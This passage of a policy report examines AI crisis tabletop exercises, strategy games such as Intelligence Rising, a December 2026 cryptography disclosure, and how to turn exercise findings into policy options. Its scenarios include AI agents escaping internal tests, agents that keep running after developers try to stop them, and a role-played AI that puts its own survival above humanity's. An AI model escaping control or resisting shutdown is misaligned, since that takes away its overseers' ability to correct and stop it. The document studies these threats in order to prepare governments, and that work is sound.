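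The order matters because delays add up. Suppose the company takes six hours to tell Washington, and Washington takes twelve to clear a message to London. London then takes another twelve to get permission to pass it on, because governments that share intelligence usually agree not to forward it without the originator's consent. Brazil waits 30 hours to learn what is attacking its hospitals. A rule that every government must pass on a warning within twelve hours therefore wouldn't guarantee that all of them hear within a day.

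### Three cabinets and FlowGPT

Shamir and colleagues used the Day After exercise format for RAND Europe's sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, and drew on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Players first faced criminals exploiting FlowGPT, a state-backed model, and then the arrival of an open-weight competitor.

The cabinet had some leverage over FlowGPT's developer in the first turn, but to use it, ministers would have had to admit that they had failed to oversee a company they had promoted, and accept the political and economic damage of acting against a strategic asset. They also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them about its risks.

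Shamir and colleagues report that players in all three countries considered much the same questions. Players debated when a wave of AI-enabled attacks stops being a routine operational problem and becomes a national crisis. To protect infrastructure, they proposed measures ranging from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on critical systems. They also discussed using the attention and money that a crisis brings to build lasting institutions.

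The players' most important decision for a cross-border response was whether to keep threat intelligence within a small group of trusted countries or share it widely, even with potential adversaries. Sharing widely can help when the criminals attack adversaries too, because those countries may be able to arrest some of them. But a detailed warning about how criminals exploit FlowGPT also shows recipients how to do it themselves.

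In their summary, Shamir and colleagues report the priorities of the three groups together rather than country by country.

| What made the crisis harder | What players wanted in place beforehand |
|---|---|
| They spent time debating what they were facing | Agreed thresholds for escalation |
| Agencies didn't know how exposed critical systems were, so they couldn't decide what to protect first | Systematic reviews of cyberdefences |
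| Only the developer could say how risky the model was | Independent experts able to evaluate it |
| Broad warnings were of little use, and so was silence | Specific, practical advice for the people most exposed |
| International negotiations were too slow | Multilateral arrangements that can start quickly |
| The developer decided what information to share | Regular reporting to government, with public funding and contracts as leverage |

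The evidence for slow negotiations is weaker than the evidence for the other findings. As in RAND's American exercises, nobody played a foreign government, so the players probably drew on their own experience of international talks or on what the organisers had written into the scenario. That experience is useful, but the sessions can't show how long three governments would need to reach an agreement.

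Making FlowGPT a national champion also simplified the crisis. France has a leading AI company in Mistral, but a Dutch cabinet would more likely face a foreign developer it had never funded. The cabinet could still threaten to cancel contracts, but if the developer were another government's strategic asset, the Dutch would first have to persuade that government to act against its own company.

### A disruption at sea

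Chatham House, the British think tank, and AI Safety Asia, which works on AI governance in the region, ran a tabletop exercise in Geneva on 7 July 2026, alongside the UN's Global Dialogue. The scenario was an AI-enabled disruption of shipping. Shipping is a good subject for rehearsing a joint response by several governments, because a ship's owner, flag, cargo and next port often belong to different countries.

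Both organisers had already called for preparation of this kind. At the AI summit in India earlier in the year, AI Safety Asia (2026) held a session on crises that unfold across borders at machine speed, which asked who would coordinate the response and who would verify what powerful systems claim. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that a crisis could lead to lasting international agreements if decision-makers are ready for it. Its recommendations include treaty texts that governments draft in advance and a formal crisis role for AI safety and security institutes.

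The format was soon used a second time, and the results were published. The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC), a network of officials, business people and academics, adapted it for a meeting of senior officials from APEC, a forum of 21 Asia-Pacific economies that includes the United States and China. According to the programme (PECC, 2026), the exercise took place on 24 August in the Chinese port of Dalian and lasted just under two hours. Participants received no scenario materials beforehand and needed no technical knowledge. They worked in two taskforces, one for the North Pacific and one for the South Pacific.

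Luo and Miailhe (2026), who both belong to PECC's member committees, report that about forty people from a dozen economies took part in the day's events. The scenario named no AI provider and avoided current disputes in the region. In each of three rounds, participants each recorded how worried they were, how much economic damage they expected and how well they understood the cause. Few organisers collect such figures, though they take very little effort to collect and include the views of quiet participants as well as talkative ones.

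Concern and expected damage rose sharply from the second round onwards, but understanding stayed low until late in the exercise. Luo and Miailhe conclude that any arrangement that waits for a confirmed cause will start too late. They also report that participants had no agreed channel for cross-border cooperation, so they improvised it late.

Some of these results were built into the scenario. The organisers decided when to reveal the cause, so the low scores for understanding are little guide to how long a real investigation would take. Luo and Miailhe also list among their findings that nobody meant any harm, and that the trouble came from interactions between systems that each did what their operators intended, but the scenario writers must have decided that beforehand. The choice was still useful, because this incident would never have triggered an alert system that covers only attacks.

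The taskforces worked separately but asked for the same things: a channel from technical staff up to trade officials, clear responsibility with a human in the loop, and common standards. They cited the International Maritime Organization, the UN body for shipping, as a precedent for handling incidents. In its briefing to the senior officials, PECC (2026) added that participants differed greatly in their ability to detect an incident and judge its consequences. Governments that receive the same warning at the same time therefore won't all respond the same way, and some may need help to interpret it.

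Participants also complained that there was no accepted way to recognise and classify AI incidents. The OECD is working on part of this problem. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* reports that the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, described an emerging common framework for reporting incidents that could grow into an international response centre. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for incident reporting so that countries and companies could learn from one another's failures, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). A full report written for learning can take weeks, but a duty officer needs a rough category within the hour and may have to change it by the next morning.

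In Dalian, the participants played regional experts who advised officials. Nobody played a government with a company to protect, so cooperation was easier to improvise than it might be in reality. A tabletop exercise on frontier AI, which the Council on Foreign Relations and RAND ran at a conference in Washington in May 2026, had a similar limitation. The conference had 33 participants from institutes in 18 countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Council of Councils Fifteenth Annual Conference* (2026), and the organisers split them into two groups. Both groups had trouble establishing who was responsible. One noted that an attack or malfunction might come from a state, a non-state group or an AI acting on its own, and called for emergency communication protocols, spare capacity in critical systems and equipment that works without digital networks. It is encouraging that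 experts from different countries agreed on these measures, but their governments weren't bargaining with one another.

### Banks and AI companies

Finance ministries and central banks may be better placed than most to run exercises with people who have the authority to act. On 16 October 2026, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). G7 finance ministers and central bank governors had met in Bangkok the day before. Their cyber experts had simulated a large cyberattack across G7 countries on 18 May. Officials had not announced a date for the AI exercises.

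Banks are a natural subject for a first exercise because many of them rely on the same providers, and AI can shorten the time between finding a weakness and exploiting it. The exercise could test whether decisions that are sensible for each country cause harm when combined. For example, seven supervisors might learn that an AI service used by their banks has a serious flaw. Each could reasonably order its own banks to disconnect, but if all seven did so on the same afternoon, payments between their countries might stop, which could do more damage than the flaw. The organisers would watch whether any supervisor calls the other six before giving the order.

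A recent case suggests that the G7 alone may be too small a group. Curi reports that a hacker from China allegedly used tools based on Chinese AI models to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then asked Claude Code, an American product, for help finding places to sell the data. Of the three countries involved, only the United States belongs to the G7.

AI companies have been rehearsing too. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company works through a range of scenarios but doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The industry's planners are considering two ways a disaster might begin. A swarm of agents could escape from a company's internal tests, or somebody could misuse a model that is already available. The company may be the only one that knows about an escape, but a foreign hospital or police force may be the first to know about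 misuse, and would need to find someone at the company who can help.

The planning Curi describes focuses mostly on Washington, where the companies expect a hostile Congress. Some members of both parties support a mandatory kill switch for advanced AI, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system. Even where a switch works, governments still need to agree on whether anyone outside the developer's country may ask for its use, and how quickly the developer must respond.

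### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In December 2026, governments had to handle a real cross-border problem that began with AI. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that were designed to withstand quantum computers and aren't affected by these weaknesses.

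Much of the sequence can be reconstructed from the companies' statement, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) and *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

| Date | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Unpublished, in the months before December | The companies find the weaknesses and promptly tell the US government |
| Unpublished, by 3 December | Britain's cyber agency hears from its American partner through classified channels |
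| 30 November | Anthropic publishes unrelated research on lattices, a kind of mathematics used in the newer methods |
| 2 December | Three US agencies tell the public that AI companies have found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, without identifying the companies or the algorithms |
| 3 December | Britain's agency confirms that the discovery is new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published research |
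| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI publicly identify themselves as the source |

Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, issued advice on the same day as the Americans. A day later, the prime minister's office backed the assessment of the US National Security Agency (NSA), according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). But the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wouldn't say who had made the discovery or why the details were secret. He told journalists those questions were "for NSA".

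In Dalian, participants cooperated late because they had no channel. Here, Britain could use a decades-old channel between intelligence partners without any new agreement on AI. The companies mention no direct warning to any other government. A country outside that partnership may have first learned of the problem from the public American announcement, even if its banks used the same cryptography.

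The circle was kept small because anyone who learns the details of an encryption flaw may be able to exploit it. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, by contrast, players wanted China's help quickly because the rogue agents threatened everyone and a warning would not have made them more dangerous. A single contact list therefore won't work for every incident. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials announced plans in September for an incident line between Washington and Beijing. That line would suit an escaped agent much better than a secret flaw in encryption.

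Secrecy also carried a risk. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, so every month that organisations keep using a weak method gives adversaries more to decrypt. The companies and the US government had to weigh this risk against the danger of revealing too much, and they consulted closely on what to disclose and when. None of the exercises in Europe, Geneva or Dalian was built around that choice; all of them began with a disruption that people could already see.

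This difference also affects the threshold at which an AI incident becomes a national crisis, which the European players wanted to agree on in advance. A threshold based on the number of hospitals or power stations out of action would not have covered the cryptography discovery. The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents probably wouldn't have applied either, because the mathematical result had harmed nobody. An agreement on alerts would have to cover dangerous discoveries separately, with fewer recipients and stricter rules on what they may pass on.

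The evidence was probably easier to check than it would have been with FlowGPT. A government can have its own cryptographers check a mathematical argument it receives, but it may need access to a model to verify claims about how the model behaves. Outsiders still had to trust the officials who vouched for the discovery, because the companies kept their methods secret. There was also no running system to stop. The companies restricted access to the findings and began strengthening safeguards on their models, but neither they nor a government could remove the weaknesses.

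The public messages worked less well. On 2 December, the three American agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer methods. The messages were consistent, because the first was for the public and the second for a small group of specialists, but everyone could read both. Many people had also just heard about Anthropic's lattice research, and Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the agencies were referring to it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the apparently conflicting warnings rattled markets. The government and the companies coordinated their statements to calm people.

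The different deadlines probably made matters worse. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027, while the NCSC kept its target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems in Britain. The gap may be justified, since two technology companies can change their systems faster than a whole country can. Still, a bank manager could reasonably wonder whether the people who knew most about the weakness were also the most worried. The European officials had asked for specific, practical advice instead of broad warnings, and advice on which date to follow would have helped.

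### Designing a cross-border exercise

An organiser can rehearse most of these problems in an afternoon with three groups of five or six people. Each group gets different powers and a different part of the Brazilian hospitals scenario.

| Government | What it knows at the start | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A company has lost track of an agent during a test and has asked officials to keep quiet | The company must hand over its records |
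| Ireland | A data centre has noticed strange traffic from an anonymous customer | The data centre must cut the customer off |
| Brazil | Three hospitals are offline, and a criminal group has falsely claimed responsibility | The hospitals must disconnect |

Four rules make this different from a session for one cabinet:

1. **Put each government in a separate room.** Players who share a table overhear one another and start solving the problem together. Each room should include somebody who knows that government well enough to explain what it would refuse to do.
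2. **Give the rooms unequal information.** Each should also have a reason to hold something back. The Americans want to protect the company, the Irish have promised their data centres confidentiality, and the Brazilians don't want to reveal how weak their hospitals' defences are. The organisers keep a list of who knows what, and update it after every message.
3. **Delay the messages.** Players write them down and give them to a controller, who delivers each one ten minutes later. If ten minutes stand for six hours, a direct warning takes six hours and one forwarded by an ally takes at least twelve. Nobody may forward a message without the sender's permission.
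4. **Set a time limit for a joint statement.** After ninety minutes, the rooms get half an hour to agree on 150 words that tell the public what has happened, who is at risk and what to do. If they fail, each room publishes its own statement, and the organisers read them out one after another.

An inject borrowed from December would make the last half-hour harder. Just before that half-hour starts, the company publishes unrelated research, and journalists mistake it for the cause of the attack. The players then have to decide whether to correct the mistake if doing so would reveal something they had agreed to keep secret.

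The organisers should record when each group learns that an AI agent is responsible, when somebody first asks Ireland to switch off the servers, and how long the answer takes. Afterwards, each group reads out the information it never shared and explains why. If the Irish group knew about the anonymous customer for an hour but nobody asked, a contact list might have solved the problem. If it received a request and refused, the governments need to agree before a real incident when a data centre may break confidentiality.

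## Role-playing games about an AI race and the agreements players reach

A crisis exercise with two scripted turns can't show how governments keep or break an international agreement over time. Governments that sign a limit on AI development have to decide repeatedly whether to respect it, and each decision depends on what they believe the others are doing. In the Brazilian hospitals exercise, the Irish players can refuse to switch off the servers, but the session ends before anyone finds out whether Brazil will help Ireland next time.

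Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, take from earlier research five conditions under which role-play is worth the effort: the outcome depends on how several parties' decisions interact, nobody knows the full range of options, many complex organisations may have to work together, large changes are likely, and the parties are in conflict. A treaty limiting advanced AI meets all five. The paper also cites evidence that both experts and novices are bad at predicting decisions in a conflict when they only imagine themselves in the other side's position, but do much better when they take the roles and play against one another. Researchers were able to check those predictions against what the real parties decided, which nobody can yet do for an AI treaty between the United States and China.

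### From free play to rules

Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) got the idea for *Intelligence Rising* from a 2017 role-play for three people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Development began in 2018. At first, players chose their own roles and could try anything, and a facilitator decided the outcome. Avin and colleagues asked players to be realistic but not too cautious, so that about one action in ten would be something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening. One game's story ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a mostly contented public living partly on a universal basic income, and China preparing to build a small city on Mars.

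Free play let players explore many possibilities, but the games had so little in common that the designers struggled to find patterns in them. In late summer 2019 they spent five days in Oxford turning the role-play into a game with rules, and they moved it online the following spring. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* describes how it works.

The four teams represent the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. After negotiating, every team commits to its moves without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator resolves them all at once. Each team gets two policy actions per turn, which can be anything from a treaty to a blockade. It also divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a chart showing which advances must come before others.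 Teams can keep policy actions and research secret.

Each team has a budget and three kinds of power: soft (influence), hard (military) and cyber. The facilitator uses these, and often dice, to decide whether an action succeeds. New AI products can create problems such as unemployment, and a score for global stability falls if nobody deals with them. Every second turn, a die roll adjusted for the economy and other circumstances decides an American presidential election.

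The game usually ends when a team builds "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can also end early if one team gains a decisive lead in power. A team that deploys radically transformative AI rolls dice to find out whether it is safe, and the team's earlier safety research affects the odds. Often more than one team deploys such an AI on the last turn, and each has to roll. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 64% with two teams and about 51% with three. A race can therefore make disaster more likely even if no team becomes less careful.

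Most sessions take four or five hours, which is a serious drawback for anyone hoping to attract ministers. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI*, 2025) that the team had spent a lot of time on a shorter version and "it just doesn't work", although an abbreviated game of about three hours exists.

### One turn, from decision to result

The following turn is invented, but it uses the game's rules and the kinds of moves its facilitators have seen.

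1. The American and Chinese governments agree to stop work on the most advanced systems until safety research is complete. Alphabet and Tencent support the deal. Everyone is in a hurry, so the inspections are weak.
2. Each team commits to its moves. Alphabet publicly assigns two units of research talent to safety and secretly assigns four to the forbidden work. The Chinese government publicly offers to host the inspectors and secretly hacks Alphabet. The American government spends both its actions on the coming election.
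3. The facilitator asks each party in private whether it is keeping the agreement, and explains that weak inspections make cheating easy. Alphabet says it is cheating.
4. Alphabet rolls one die for each unit of talent on the secret project. If it needs a five or a six on at least one of four dice, its chance is about 80%. It succeeds. The facilitator compares the two sides' cyber power, rolls again, and rules that the Chinese hackers got in.
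5. The facilitator announces to everybody that safety research has advanced, and tells the Chinese team privately what Alphabet has done. The American team doesn't know that its own company has broken the agreement.

The Chinese players now face a problem that arose from play rather than from a script. They could accuse Alphabet, but that would reveal the hack. They could also start forbidden research of their own, or attack before Alphabet finishes. Each choice leads to a different third turn. Meanwhile, the American players may keep defending the agreement in good faith.

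### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

*Strategic Insights* covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling nearly 200 hours. Its exact figures are mostly about who played. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups, including seven university courses, seven think tanks or other non-governmental organisations and four AI companies. Governments are not among the client types listed. In 39 games, at least some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, though eight were fully remote.

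The evidence about what the players did is weaker. The facilitators filled in a documentation form for only 17 of the games. For the paper, three facilitators who had also designed the game each listed the patterns they remembered, aided by notes from their own forms. A colleague who had never run a game then led them in grouping the answers. The three had shared their impressions with each other for years, so their agreement doesn't count as three independent observations. The middle column below is therefore mostly a record of impressions, even where the wording suggests a count.

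| What happened | How often, according to the facilitators | What the rules contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies raced one another | Almost always, when research was public | Companies pull ahead unless governments act |
| Players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly | In a few games | Players may agree to anything, but teams have separate victory conditions |
| Somebody broke such an agreement | Usually | The facilitator can ask each party in secret whether it will cheat |
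| Somebody stole AI models or research secrets | Among the most common events | Cyber power and secret actions make theft possible |
| The side that was behind attacked the leader | In quite a few games | The leader's success may end the game |
| China seized Taiwan's chip factories, mainly for computing power | In about a third of the most recent games | No rule calls for it |
| A team delayed a finished system because of immediate safety concerns | Never | The facilitator offered the choice in almost every game |

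The last row is probably the most reliable, because a facilitator would likely remember an exception. The result is also striking, since many players knew about AI risk and, playing company executives, had spent earlier turns telling governments how important safety was. Players were more willing to stop before anyone had a finished system, and the facilitators report that pausing at that stage often prevented a catastrophe.

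In the first structured games, Avin and colleagues found that players reached agreements more easily if they began early and kept extending them, or if they recognised a common threat, such as a major accident or an unsafe system nearing completion. In the later games, players who left negotiations until the end usually failed to reach an agreement. When they did rush one through, somebody often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or fighting. Starting early didn't guarantee success, because governments that had acted firmly on safety in the first turns sometimes lost interest and moved on to other goals.

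Some agreements also failed because they didn't cover what would happen to the side that came second. A government that expected its rival to dominate the world had reason to attack first, even if the rival's AI was perfectly safe. The facilitators came to think that a treaty often needs to guarantee both countries' autonomy and values after one of them succeeds. They concede that this is very hard to enforce. Each country would need to check that the other had built the guarantee into its AI, which would mean inspecting what may be the other's most secret project.

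Cyber operations made trust harder to maintain. Teams could build up cyber power in secret, whereas rivals usually noticed a military build-up, and the facilitators thought this made cyber power more destabilising than military power. Late in the game, one bloc often led in research and the other in hacking. A single successful theft on the final turn could then put both blocs within reach of transformative AI at once, with no time left to negotiate. According to the paper, players rarely prioritised rigorous audits of the companies, which might have exposed cheating earlier.

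Shocks could help or harm an agreement. When China blockaded or invaded Taiwan in a game, the loss of chips slowed AI development without stopping it, and governments trusted each other less. American elections could undo years of diplomacy. The facilitators found a change from a Democratic to a Republican president especially disruptive, though the effect depended on how players portrayed the new president. Even American players had trouble switching parties. Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025 that the race was "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States".

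Accidents may encourage cooperation less in reality than in a game. The four teams in a game are in one room and hear about an accident at the same moment from a facilitator they trust, while real governments may first have to be convinced that it happened. The Hugging Face breach didn't persuade the United States or China to sign the September appeal.

### Whether the rules produce the race

Players may race because the game presents their situation as a race, and the designers concede part of this. They built the game so that companies would pull ahead if governments did nothing, and made progress faster than they expected, so that players would feel how quickly things could change. They also call the game "implicitly zero sum", meaning that one team's gain is another's loss. The victory conditions do encourage teams to think this way, but the label isn't quite accurate because an unsafe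 AI can make everybody lose.

A game's scoring can reward teams for breaking a safety agreement. Suppose two teams have agreed to wait until safety research is finished. If both wait, the first transformative AI has a 90% chance of being safe, and each team is equally likely to build it. If one team cheats, it will certainly be first, but its system has only a 60% chance of being safe. Each team scores a safe win for itself as 1, and scores both a catastrophe and a win for its rival as 0. A team's expected score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if it waits and 0.60 if it cheats. A team trying to maximize its score will therefore cheat, even though this raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 40%.

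If a treaty protects whoever comes second, so that a rival's safe win is worth 0.6 instead of 0, waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.72, and the same team keeps the agreement. Inspections can have the same effect without the guarantee. If a team that is caught gets nothing, cheating is worth less than waiting once inspectors catch more than a quarter of attempts. Both results assume that the other side is honest, and a team that suspects its rival of cheating has less reason to wait.

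Formal models also depend on assumptions about how much winning is worth. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. In the model, the United States and China sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeated play makes the competition worse, even though repetition often helps cooperation by letting players punish cheats. In another RAND model, the choice between speed and restraint depends on how leaders weigh the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks. If a role-playing game and a model both assume that winning is worth nearly everything, the fact that both predict a race is weak evidence that one will happen.

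One of the designers' defences is that they made *Intelligence Rising* mainly for teaching, and a teacher can reasonably exaggerate a danger to make students notice it. This is a good defence of the game but a weaker one of the paper, which also uses the game to draw lessons for governments.

They add that AI progress has been closer to the game's accelerated pace than to their own forecasts. This vindicates the technology tree, which is impressive for a chart drawn up around 2020. But it doesn't show whether a real president would break a treaty, because the game's rules about winning are a separate assumption from its rules about speed, and only the rules about speed have been borne out.

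The designers included only four teams because a few companies and governments have most of the power over advanced AI. In the early free-form games, they tried adding actors without major AI research or authority over it, and these rarely changed the outcome. However, the facilitators decided what those actors could achieve, so the results partly reflected the facilitators' own opinions. The four-team format also leaves little room for middle powers, like most of the countries behind the September appeal. An organiser who wants to know whether such a coalition can influence a holdout would need to add one. The designers also admit that innovative start-ups are a gap in the game, appearing only as outside shocks although by 2024 they were producing some of the best AI systems.

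Some of the players' behaviour is harder to attribute to the rules. In many games, the players representing the Chinese government and its company sat together and planned as one team, although the facilitator had presented them as separate and nobody had told them to cooperate. Players acting as China also took safety at least as seriously as those acting as the United States. But most players were American or European, so these results are better evidence of how Westerners imagine China than of what Beijing would do.

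An organiser can test the objection by changing one rule at a time. Two similar groups could play the same game, one with separate victories and the other with a shared victory for every team that keeps an agreement. If only the first group races, the scoring is the cause. The private question about cheating should be tested separately, because it may suggest cheating to players who had not considered it. The facilitator would ask the question as usual in one version, while in the other, teams would have to think of cheating themselves and spend one of their two policy actions on it.

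The refusal to delay a finished system needs a different test. Players know the session is nearly over, so they won't have to live with the consequences, and nobody can punish them in a later turn. An organiser could promise two more turns to any group that delays. If teams still deploy at once, the approaching end of the session probably wasn't the main reason.

### A faster race with the AI at the table

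The designers want other teams to build similar games so they can compare results. The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, has a tabletop exercise that differs from theirs in useful ways. In *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance describes a session that begins in January 2028, just after a leading American company has built an AI that codes as well as its best engineers. Players represent the American government, the company's leaders, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. A facilitator called "Reality" plays everyone else and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

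| | *Intelligence Rising* | AI Futures Project exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Time represented by a turn | Two years | One to three months |
| Time covered by a session | Often 10 to 14 years | Roughly 6 to 24 months, at half an hour per turn |
| AI progress | Depends on players' research and dice | Follows the pace of a published forecast |
| The AI | A technology that teams build | A player with goals of its own |

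The faster exercise gives governments almost no time to build trust, so it can't test the facilitators' advice to start negotiating years ahead. It is better suited to testing whether an existing agreement can survive a sudden advance. The forecast also sets how quickly AI improves, which *Intelligence Rising* leaves partly to the players, so the objection about built-in results applies to this exercise at least as strongly.

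Having someone play the AI adds a way for an agreement to fail that *Intelligence Rising* mostly leaves to a safety roll at the end. In *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes playing the AI in a session with about a dozen people. He rolled dice at the start to determine its values and got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Two governments could both keep a treaty while such an AI worked against it. Adler also points out that a human can't think of everything a superintelligence might do, so the exercise may understate the danger in its later rounds.

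Adler's account covers a single session, so it can't confirm how often agreements form or break. To measure that, facilitators of both games would need to record, in every session, the turn in which players signed an agreement, who broke it and when, how long the others took to find out, and what they did next. This would take a few minutes per game, and after another 43 games, reports could give frequencies instead of words like "few" and "usually".

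## Turning discussion into policy options

Ministers cannot act on most of the notes that an exercise produces. A line such as "participants stressed the importance of cooperation" does not specify an action. To turn it into a policy option, the organisers have to work out what the players were unable to do and who could change that.

### From a note to an action

RAND's analysts sort their notes into judgements, capabilities and playbooks. As Smith and colleagues explain, each calls for different work before a crisis. If players couldn't make a judgement, somebody needs to gather information or do the analysis. A missing capability needs investment, and a missing playbook needs to be written and tested.

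In Robot Insurgency, the question of which robots and control systems to shut down led to entries under all three headings. The government would need to find out what is in use. Players lacked the capability for a targeted shutdown, which would depend on manufacturers' help and perhaps manual backups. The playbook was a plan for shutting systems down without catastrophic effects on the people who rely on them.

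Some gaps are much easier to close. Players in Robot Insurgency didn't know how their emergency measures would affect the economy, but economists could estimate those effects in advance. In Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what each of them meant by AGI. Officials could remove part of that disagreement by settling on a definition beforehand.

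Organisers can easily write a remedy into their description of a problem by mistake. The Missouri State Emergency Management Agency's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan*, a template for reporting on exercises, requires them to state each gap without recommending anything and to analyse its causes separately. If organisers write "Players had no hotline to Beijing", they have already assumed that the remedy is a hotline. Writing "Players could not reach the Chinese government within an hour" lets them also consider a liaison officer at the embassy or a contact at a Chinese company, which might be quicker to arrange.

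The template then asks for a corrective action, a responsible organisation, a contact person, and start and completion dates. These fields are enough for a repair that should happen anyway, but an option for a crisis that may never come also needs a trigger (the event that puts it into effect) and a cost that ministers can weigh against the benefit. The gaps in the following table come from Robot Insurgency, but the rest is invented.

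| Gap | Action | Owner | Trigger | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players couldn't tell whether an attack by an AI agent was deliberate | Sign contracts under which AI developers lend analysts within 12 hours | National cyber agency | An attack disrupts two critical sectors, and nobody has identified the source after six hours | Annual fees, and the risk that a developer investigates its own model |
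| Players couldn't trust ordinary communications | Install and regularly test a network that doesn't depend on public systems | Interior ministry | Officials find an attacker inside the telephone network | Equipment, and staff time for the tests |
| Players had no rules for fighting an autonomous AI agent | Write rules of engagement and rehearse them | Defence ministry | An agent keeps running after its developer has tried to stop it | Months of legal work, and rules that may not fit the actual threat |

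All three actions need a completion date as well as a trigger, because a government can't negotiate a contract with a developer during an attack.

It is harder to find an owner for an international option. If ten governments agree that "states should share warnings", each can wait for the others to act. The organisers should name one government or body to lead and give it the chance to refuse, since an agency that was absent from the exercise hasn't agreed to anything. Pushkarewicz (2020) recommends holding a separate improvement planning workshop soon after an exercise to agree on the actions, the deadlines and who is responsible. The people who attend are often not those who took part in the exercise. For an alert system, the workshop would need somebody from each finance ministry, although finance officials may have had no part in the simulated crisis.

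### No-regret options and necessary bets

Even a carefully written list of policy options can be too long to use. The OECD's expert group on AI futures collected 66 possible policy solutions and approaches to governance. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents the ten that the group chose as priorities, including clearer liability rules and measures against competitive races. Scenarios can help a government see which measures depend on a particular future, which a list of priorities doesn't show.

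CIGI sorted the options from its five Ottawa scenarios into no-regret options and necessary bets. A no-regret option is worth taking in all or most of the scenarios. A necessary bet is one a government needs to avoid the worst outcome in a single scenario, though it may prove unneeded.

| Type | Scenario | Examples from CIGI's list |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret option | All or several | Monitor AI incidents and prepare a coordinated emergency response; protect whistleblowers; strengthen cyberdefences; keep physical copies of essential knowledge in case the internet shuts down |
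| Necessary bet | AI Stall | Speed up the adoption of AI by removing regulatory obstacles |
| Necessary bet | Precarious Precipice | Agree on international limits to the automation of society, if needed to keep people involved in decisions |
| Necessary bet | Hypercompetition | Coordinate how countries use their superintelligences, to avoid conflict |
| Necessary bet | Hyperpower | Use antitrust measures to prevent one actor from gaining sole control |
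| Necessary bet | Rogue Superintelligence | Be able to stop anyone from building a superintelligence until there is enough evidence that people can control it |

The categories overlap. For example, both lists include limits on the use of AI in key military decisions, but the bet also includes protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation". A government might accept the limits in any future but consider the sabotage protocols a gamble.

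The usual advice is to carry out the no-regret options first and develop the bets only enough to have them ready if needed. CIGI argues that this may be too slow for AI, because capabilities could jump and measures started afterwards may come too late to prevent a catastrophe. It says governments may therefore need to implement both kinds of option as soon as possible, and considers the cost modest compared with the risks and the potential benefits.

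CIGI's case for starting early is good, but it doesn't justify every bet on the list or help a minister choose between bets that conflict. A government can remove obstacles to AI in offices while keeping it out of nuclear command, but it can't promote the fastest possible adoption and also enforce a limit on how much of society is automated.

A policy chosen with one scenario in mind can also make another more likely. CIGI lists antitrust policy among the forces that increase the number of leading developers, so breaking up a dominant company to avoid Hyperpower could make Hypercompetition, with its risk of war, more likely. Protocols for sabotage carry a similar danger, since a rival that discovers them may mistake them for preparations to attack.

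CIGI gives no figures to show that the cost of the individual measures would be modest, and it chose them without considering whether they were politically feasible. Some, such as drafting an emergency plan, would be cheap. A limit on automation might not be, because CIGI proposes it for a scenario in which it expects AI to bring massive economic gains. If the danger proved smaller than feared, a country that imposed the limit would have given up some of those gains unnecessarily.

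A more selective rule is to compare how long a measure takes to prepare with how much warning the government can expect. Suppose a treaty on superintelligence would take four years to negotiate and bring into force, and governments could expect one year's warning. They would have to complete three years of the work before the warning came. An emergency order that lawyers can draft in three months could wait until the warning. The bet on AI Stall could also wait, because governments would have plenty of time to revise their regulations after noticing a stall.

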